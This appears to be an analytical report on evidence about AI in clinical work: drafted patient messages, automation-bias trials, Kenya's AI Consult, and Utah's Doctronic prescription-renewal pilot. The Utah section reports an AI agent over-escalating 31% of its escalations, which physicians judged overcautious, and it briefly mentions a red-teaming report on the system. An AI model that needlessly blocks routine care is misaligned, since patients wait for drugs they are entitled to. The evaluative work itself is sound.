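*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which edits about clinical interpretation took the most time per message. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could therefore save a good deal of time by giving the model accurate appointment information, without reducing the time physicians spend on clinical questions.

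Low use of drafts limits the time they can save, but it also limits the harm they can do. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 drafts, 710 (7.1%) are dangerous, and clinicians catch a third of the dangerous drafts they edit. About 473 dangerous replies would reach patients if clinicians started from every draft, compared with about 95 if they started from a random 20%. The true number at 20% would probably be lower, because clinicians are more likely to discard a draft that looks wrong. These rates come from different studies and models, so the totals are not a forecast. But a hospital that persuades its staff to use more drafts should expect more errors to reach patients, unless the drafts or the checking also improve.

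### What the Dartmouth study measured

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented an analysis that drew on 146,000 portal conversations. The university's release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The study did not measure how long either task took, and the release lists editing time as a subject for future work. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured how closely AI drafts resembled replies clinicians had written themselves.

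About 144,000 of the conversations served as training data. The tests used 700 messages: 600 from real patients and 100 that were partly synthetic. For each message, an LLM judge looked for every sentence of the clinician's reply in the AI draft. Sentences with no match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover text in the draft counted as text to delete. Two quantities follow. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The score combines them:

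**edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

If a ten-sentence draft and a five-sentence reply have two sentences in common, precision is 20%, recall is 40%, and the score is 0.27. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 27% reduction in editing. The best models in their tests scored 0.25 and 0.26, so by that reading roughly three quarters of the editing would remain.

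That interpretation needs some care because the score counts additions and deletions equally, although deleting eight unwanted sentences can take seconds and writing three new ones takes longer. The standard is also very strict. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, on a sample of 40 messages, the score was only 0.24. By this measure, the best models were about as useful as a colleague. A low score can therefore reflect differences between clinicians as well as bad drafts. Clinicians also often disagree when they grade AI output.

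The score also assumes that clinicians edit until the draft matches what they would have written, which the oncologists at Mass General Brigham did not do. Real editing probably takes less work than the Dartmouth figures imply, partly because clinicians accept good text in words they wouldn't have chosen, and partly because they accept text they should have changed. Both would shorten editing times, so those times can't be used to tell them apart.

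Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says in the release that physicians he works with report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of a draft, and that editing 75% might take longer than starting from scratch. These informed guesses fit the idea that drafts help with routine messages and get in the way on difficult ones.

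The study also compared the content of the replies, which is more informative about safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

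A physician who only corrected the draft's wording would not have asked that question. The missed ketoacidosis in the portal simulation was similar, because both drafts gave an ordinary explanation too soon. Extra training raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, so developers can reduce the problem. Until they do, clinicians reviewing a draft need to check for missing questions.

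### Errors in sent messages

We found no 2026 study that counts errors in the messages clinicians actually sent. Garcia and colleagues reported no adverse safety signals at Stanford, but they set out to measure use, time, usability and well-being.

The data for such a study already exist. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 sets of patient messages, AI drafts and clinicians' final replies from Stanford, and used them to build an automatic error checker for drafts (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*). A physician reviewed 100 drafts and found errors in 57. That overstates the usual rate, because the team chose half of the 100 from drafts that an automatic checker had flagged. Even so, at least seven of the 50 unflagged drafts must have contained an error. The errors ranged from clinical mistakes to a lack of empathy, so most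 may have been harmless.

Researchers could now compare those drafts with the replies patients received and count how many errors survived. They would have to separate edited drafts from replies written from scratch, because a clinician who ignored a bad draft did not catch its error in the way that one who corrected it did. They would also need several physicians to judge the drafts. The study would be the first to measure how often clinicians catch draft errors in live messages, and its sample would be large enough to include rare and serious mistakes.

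An automatic checker might help clinicians before they send a reply, but the Stanford checker is not reliable enough to decide which drafts they check closely. The better of its two versions compared each draft with clinicians' past replies to similar messages. It flagged 36 of the 100 drafts, so it must have missed at least 21 of the 57 in which the physician found errors. If clinicians assume an unflagged draft is safe, they may check the missed drafts less carefully than they would have without the software.

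Changes to the screen could also help physicians catch more errors. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical details such as medication names. Highlighting might have helped with the typing error, but it can't flag ketoacidosis in a draft that never mentions it. The researchers who interviewed the 40 patients recommend software that prevents clinicians from sending a draft they have not reviewed. Such software can confirm that someone opened a message or scrolled to the end, but it would not have stopped the physicians who edited a flawed draft and left the error in.

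Seegmiller and colleagues raise a more promising idea, prompting clinicians with topics instead of finished text. If the tool only suggested asking about other symptoms, the physician would write the reply and have no ready-made diagnosis to accept. This would save less typing than a full draft, though, and hospitals bought these tools mainly to reduce work. Researchers could compare topic prompts, highlighting and ordinary drafts by giving physicians the same messages with the same seeded errors. I found no published comparison of this kind.

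## Trials in which physicians received wrong advice from a language model

In the simulation with 18 patient messages, every physician worked from an AI draft, so the catch rate of about a third doesn't measure how much the flawed drafts changed their decisions. To measure that, researchers need to give some physicians correct advice and others flawed advice on the same cases. A team in Lahore did this in 2025 with physicians who had taken a course in checking language model output.

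### Three flawed recommendations out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to open ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case alongside their usual references. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

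*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order, so physicians could not learn where to expect the flawed ones.

For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Under the scoring in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a plausible diagnosis earned one point. Findings and next steps earned one point if partly correct and two if completely correct. The final choice earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was reasonable. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

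Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was larger for the final diagnosis, where the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in the final diagnosis implies a gap of about 29 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice had no effect on the rest, it lowered the scores of those who consulted ChatGPT by about 41 points on the flawed cases. Both estimates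 are rough, but they suggest that the published difference understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. A clinician who has to approve an agent's work can't skip the recommendation, as almost a third of these physicians did.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without ChatGPT. The 14-point difference therefore combines two effects. Flawed advice may have led physicians away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone, and it also deprived them of the help the other group received. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool would want to separate these effects. The trial also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course reduced the damage. It does show that physicians taught to check the advice still did much worse when the advice was wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the trial's protocol,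 gives measuring this effect as the trial's aim.

Physicians might do better in a clinic, where they could ask a real patient a question that exposes the error and would have more reason to be careful. But they might do worse if errors are less common there. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained an error, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Fluent writing may also make errors easier to accept. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. The Lahore trial did not test it either, because all the advice came in ChatGPT's usual style.

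### Warning physicians about doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which the same researchers tested a countermeasure on 72 physicians trained in AI, using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician could consult recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a confidence rating and a coloured light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the rating.

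According to the registration details on Syfrah (2026), the light is red if the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time and the three models' confidence ratings for a recommendation are 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the physician sees red.

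The physicians with the extra cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. Because the score pools all six cases, some of the gain may have come from physicians trusting correct advice more readily rather than catching more errors.

The gain from the cues was about half the size of the 14-point loss in the first trial, but the two figures are not comparable because the researchers changed the scoring. The best final diagnosis earned two points in the first trial and 18 in the second. If markers gave one score for the supporting findings and one for the opposing findings of each diagnosis, the final choice counted for about 9% of the total in the first trial and 60% in the second. The second trial also had no group that received error-free advice, so it did not measure how much of the damage from wrong advice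 the cues undid.

I am more doubtful that the coloured light would work well on errors that a model makes by itself. The researchers planted these errors, so other models had a fair chance of detecting them. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, as an LLM judge can share an agent's, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong recommendation. A trial that used ChatGPT's own mistakes would be a harder test.

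Another possible countermeasure is for physicians to commit to a judgement before they see the advice. The Lahore team did not test this, but a tool in Kenya works in roughly this order.

### A model that reviews the clinician

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o to develop AI Consult, a tool that checks the decisions clinicians make. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another, the model reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to follow.

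WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold. She received a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri is a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers deliver most primary care in Kenya, often with no senior colleague to consult.

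Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the tool at 15 clinics from January to April 2025 (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The paper's abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. The tool used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

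A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results for the main period, which began in March, and the error rates for visits that ended on a green or red light. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran in the background and recorded the colours it would have shown.

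| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% interval) | Kappa between two physicians | Error rate, final light green | Error rate, final light red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) | 0.260 | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) | 0.285 | 30.7% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) | 0.232 | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) | 0.223 | 33.6% | 68.1% |

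The reductions are relative to the group without AI Consult. Korom and colleagues estimate that clinicians would need to use AI Consult in about 14 visits to avoid one treatment error. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. The panel also found errors in a third of the treatments that ended on a green light. For tests, the error rate differed little by colour.

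The panel did not grade very consistently, however. Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits. Their treatment scores were within one point 67.1% of the time, compared with 52% for two people choosing at random from a five-point scale. The kappa of 0.223 corresponds to agreement on whether a treatment contained an error about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The graders had detailed training and worked examples for every score, so a badly designed form does not fully explain the disagreement.

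Inconsistent grading doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups. The graders didn't know who had the tool, so random disagreement was more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. The graders saw only the written record, which is a bigger problem. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record, and a clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer gets a worse score than one who records it. Better record-keeping probably explains part of the large improvement in history-taking, but it explains less of the fall in wrong medications, which the panel also found.

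OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. Its models also graded the records, and their grades showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's grades. I give more weight to the physicians' figure, since GPT-4.1 may give higher grades to notes that another GPT model helped shape.

### Clinicians who ignored good warnings

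Korom and colleagues found that showing clinicians a warning often had no effect. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red light, and the rate was similar whether or not the clinician could see the lights. The treatment benefit in the first month was 4.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. Penda's reviewers considered most of the warnings good. Penda then assigned a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved and ranked them against their peers. The share of visits ending with a red light fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

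Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits with an initial red light fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts. But the least responsive clinicians left more warnings unresolved towards the end. An average catch rate could therefore look acceptable even if a few clinicians ignored nearly every warning.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

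Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's safety reports in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Staff file these reports when they notice a problem, so harm that nobody connected with the visit could have gone unreported. Sofi writes in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died during the study, and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, according to Sofi, the clinician ignored several red alerts.

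### A larger test of patient outcomes

A randomised trial of the same tool began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no role in it, but had given Penda free computing credits and advice while Penda developed the tool. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

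The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

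The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which is easy to miss in WEMU's account of a "23% decrease" in treatment failures. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, comparing totals mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjustment is reasonable, but the reversal is a good reason not to repeat the 23% figure without its interval.

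The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier study, and any habits they kept from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

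There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 fully or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's own team had audited an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in 99 usable cases. By the rule for zero errors, that result was still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

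Clinicians followed the advice fully after 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly after 573 and not at all after 232. The six physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of those were outright rejections, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. In most of these, the clinician probably acted on only part of a good warning.

### How wrong advice can do harm while the tool helps

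The Lahore and Nairobi results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In Lahore, the researchers made half of one group's advice wrong and measured what that did. In Nairobi, the model gave whatever advice it produced, and most of the red alerts were right. The average effect of an alert depends on both possibilities:

**net effect per alert = (share right × gain when right) − (share wrong × loss when wrong)**

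When 91.8% of alerts are appropriate and 4.2% are unsafe or inappropriate, the harm cancels out the benefit only if a wrong alert does about 22 times as much harm as a right one does good. If half of the alerts were wrong, the harm would cancel out the benefit if a wrong alert did just as much harm as a right one did good. A clinic can therefore make fewer errors overall even if its clinicians are as easily misled as the physicians in Lahore. Patients who receive wrong advice are still worse off, and one missed heart attack could outweigh many small improvements to the records.

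Whether clinicians see the advice before or after forming their own view probably matters too. In Lahore, physicians could read ChatGPT's diagnosis first. AI Consult responds only after the clinician has written something down, and many of its alerts recommend a further check. Njeri's alert, for example, prompted her to listen for herself rather than simply accept a diagnosis of heart disease. This approach should make wrong advice less dangerous, though neither Kenyan study compared the two orders. However, clinicians who have already made up their minds may be quicker to dismiss a good warning.

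Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, by testing whether the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment differed from those of physicians who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, with an F1 score of 0.57. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment. A physician can adopt a mistaken idea and write it up in their own words, and a few such cases would be hard to detect among many ordinary notes.

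### Physicians with a model and the model alone

If physicians often ignore good advice and sometimes follow bad advice, a model might do better without them. That possibility is central to the policy argument for removing the human from some decisions. The best-known evidence is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which is now old because it reports a trial run in late 2023 with GPT-4. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and half had only the references.

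*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median diagnostic scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians who had only references, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only references (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

These results don't show that GPT-4 would have been a better doctor. In each case, someone had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which details to include. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers that listed findings for and against each diagnosis. A language model can produce these in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out what seems obvious. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written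 cases or similar structured tasks. It also cites a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians did improve modestly when they received the information in stages.

Newer models have probably widened the gap on written cases, but the physicians' part of the problem remains. In a comparison of g-AMIE's drafts before and after editing, the overseers' edits worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it, perhaps partly because the drafts were already strong.

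The red alerts in the 2026 Kenyan paper allow a rougher comparison from real visits, using GPT-4o as released in May 2025. If software had carried out the advice in all 1,000 alerts, 42 of the resulting actions would have been unsafe or inappropriate in the panel's judgement. The clinicians were free to choose how to respond, and the panel considered 716 of their responses unjustified. However, the 716 include every good suggestion that a clinician followed only in part, and the panel did not count how many of those lapses endangered anyone.

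The comparison also leaves out visits in which the model raised no alarm. In the 2025 study, a third of treatments with a green light contained an error by the graders' standard, and a model working alone would have left all of them unchanged. Some alerts also require someone to examine the patient. GPT-4o could detect from the record that the baby's heart was beating too fast, but Njeri had to use the stethoscope.

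## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI agent that may eventually renew prescriptions before a physician reviews them, whereas the physicians in Lahore and Nairobi could disregard the model's advice. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company that offers free AI chats about symptoms and $39 video visits with physicians. A state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company so the company can test a product under state supervision.

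The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the pilot. Both sides signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Patients began using the agent around the start of 2026. In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The agreement then reduces this review in steps.

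### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug, chooses a pharmacy, uploads an ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The patient also photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches the ID. The agent then looks up the patient's dispensing history in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data. If the history shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agent must escalate the case to a physician.

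Next, the agent asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it still works, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medications. It also asks about recent laboratory tests. Suppose a woman wants another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The agent should recommend a renewal if her dose matches the record and she reports no problems, but it should escalate if she says she now feels faint when she stands up.

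The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It covers about 190 drugs, including vitamin D, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Drug Topics (2026) reports that the prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, but patients can still sue Doctronic.

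### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | After the agent has issued the prescription |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | After the agent has issued the prescription |

Press accounts describe the review terms differently from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a report by Politico, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Drug Topics refers to the first 250 requests. The agreement counts patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement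 requires review of every decision in that phase, and sampling begins only in phase three. The office's director can amend these terms in writing, but a state letter from April 2026 still described phase two as clinician review soon after each prescription.

The number of cases physicians review before the agent acts alone depends heavily on whether the threshold is 250 prescriptions per drug class or 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the per-class threshold would require physicians to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, the average is about 1.3 patients per drug. Common drugs will account for most of those cases, so the agent could start renewing a less common drug in phase two even though no physician has ever checked how it handles that drug.

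The agreement requires Doctronic to report several measures, including the share of requests the agent approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state has said only that the agent must show "consistent safety" before phase two. Officials can therefore use their judgement, but nobody has said in advance which result would keep the pilot in phase one.

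In phase two, the patient may already have the tablets by the time a physician notices a mistake, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. A phone call the next day would prevent most of the harm from many long-term drugs, but it could be too late for a drug that the patient should not take even once. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the state that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

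Phase three relies heavily on the sample. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 renewals, ten of them dangerous, a random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If reviewers recognised a third of the dangerous renewals they read, roughly the catch rate in the portal-message simulation, their chance of catching at least one would be about 15%. Doctronic also plans to have an LLM judge review every conversation, which would help catch errors that the agent makes but the judge does not.

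### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to read a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

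For 1,000 requests, these rates give the following totals:

| Agent's decision | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | about 655 | about 65 |
| Escalated to a physician | 280 | about 193 | about 87 |

The agent and the first physician therefore agreed on about 848 of the 1,000, for a kappa of about 0.61. That is higher than many of the kappas reported for clinicians who grade AI output. But the physicians were reviewing recommendations the agent had already made, so automation bias could have raised the kappa. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also does not require the company to seed errors among the renewals, which would have measured how often the physicians catch mistakes.

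Of the 65 recommendations that the first physician queried, about 22 remained in doubt after a second physician had read them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate the disagreements between the agent and physicians. The ratings were "no risk", "minor risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

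These ratings are reassuring about the disagreements. But nobody rated the cases on which the agent and the physician agreed, so the ratings leave out any dangerous renewal that both judged acceptable.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, and that phase was limited to 250 patients. If the state kept to the limit, the results come from at most 250 people, some of whom renewed several drugs. A total of 250 requests would have produced 180 recommendations, and a 91% agreement rate among those would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. The state may have extended phase one beyond 250 patients, which would make the figures more precise.

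The agent's 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests also use physicians' time and make some patients wait for a drug they need. The state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to make the agent less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

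Such tuning would weaken the evidence from phase one. If the agent learned to renew exactly those 87 cases, it would approve about 81% of requests instead of 72%, with no loss of safety. In practice, it would probably also renew some of the 193 cases that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The physicians' agreement with the earlier, more cautious agent would not show how many.

### A second reading that could only raise the score

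The state's results also include a higher figure, 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that either the first or the second physician considered appropriate. But according to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician read only the cases that the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

A second reading of this kind can raise the agreement rate but cannot lower it. When the second physician sides with the agent, a disagreement is removed from the count; otherwise the count stays the same. Second physicians did not see the renewals that the first had approved, so they could not object to any of them.

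The published rates allow a rough estimate of what a full second reading might have found. Suppose the second physician had queried renewals at the same rate as the first, or about 65 of the 720. If their queries overlapped only on the 22 renewals that remained in doubt, the second physician would have queried about 43 of the 655 that the first approved. Both physicians would then have approved about 612 of the 720, or 85%.

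| Way of counting agreement with the agent's recommendations | Share of 720 |
|---|---|
| Either physician approved | 97% |
| First physician approved | 91% |
| Both physicians approved (estimate) | 85% |

None of the three figures is the true rate of correct renewals. The 97% figure would be a fair estimate if every overturned query was a false alarm. Some probably were, since physicians differ in how much information they want before renewing a drug. The state attributes the difference to expected disagreement between reviewers. But the same disagreement implies that some approvals were too generous, and only a second review of the approvals could find them.

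State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the agent "as often as they agree with each other". The estimate above is consistent with this, because it implies that two physicians would reach the same verdict on about 88% of the recommended renewals. Corrected for chance, that level of agreement is a kappa of only about 0.27. As with LLM judges, matching a panel whose members often disagree with each other is weak evidence of safety.

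### Reviewers who work for the company

The physicians in the five-month results were Doctronic's own. This is practical because the company needs physicians to handle escalations anyway and can train them in the system. They queried about one in 11 renewals, and their tie to the company doesn't mean that they approved renewals they thought were unsafe.

But the company needs high agreement rates to reach the next phase, and its physicians decide what counts as agreement, including whether a missing blood test matters and whether an escalation was overcautious. In most of the queried cases, the second company physician overruled the first. If colleagues usually overturn a reviewer's queries, the reviewer may well start to raise fewer of them, and the agreement rate would rise even if the agent had not improved.

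Doctronic's earlier evidence has a similar weakness. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent care visits in which the agent's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both founders co-wrote the study, which measured agreement and involved patients with new complaints, not patients renewing a long-term prescription. It provides little support for Oskowitz's claim, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

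The state has since started an independent review. Its slides list both a third-party evaluation and "third-party validation of reported data". The validation may only confirm that Doctronic counted its cases correctly. That is useful, but it would reproduce the 91% without showing whether the physicians were right. To find missed errors, outside physicians would have to read a random sample of the approvals, preferably with the patient's full medical record and without knowing what the agent had recommended.

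The status page mentions one other outside check, a third-party red-teaming report for which testers tried to make the system misbehave. The report identified possible weaknesses when users deliberately attack the system. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the agent from prescribing controlled substances.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

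Even an honest and observant reviewer can't learn much about rare errors from 250 cases. The rule of three, applied earlier to Hippocratic AI's test calls, puts the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at 3 divided by the number of cases without a serious error, with 95% confidence.

The limit is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.3% for 1,000 cases. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that issued 10,000 renewals a month would make 30 serious errors a month.

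The true rate may be far below these limits, but the limits assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only a third, the limits rise to about 3.6% and 0.9%.

The rule also treats every renewal as equally risky, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, while wrongly renewing vitamin D will usually do no harm. A blood thinner that accounts for 4% of cases would appear about 50 times among the 1,250 in the first two phases. Even if none of those 50 renewals were wrong, the upper limit on the drug's error rate would be about 6%. A low error rate across all drugs is therefore weak evidence that the dangerous ones are being renewed safely.

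The patients may also change, since the first people to try such a service probably find apps easy to use and may be healthier than later users. The state office has acknowledged that an unknown self-selection bias makes it hard to judge how safe the agent would be in the wider population.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on physicians' licences, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request on 20 April. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling a drug without being assessed can spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

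The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the results. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

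The reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because a patient in phase one has a physician's approval as well as the agent's. It is a weaker answer to the board's wider concern, because the pilot is testing whether the state can safely remove the physician's approval, and that approval can't show that the later phases are safe. The quality of the approval also depends on how much the reviewing physician knows about the patient.

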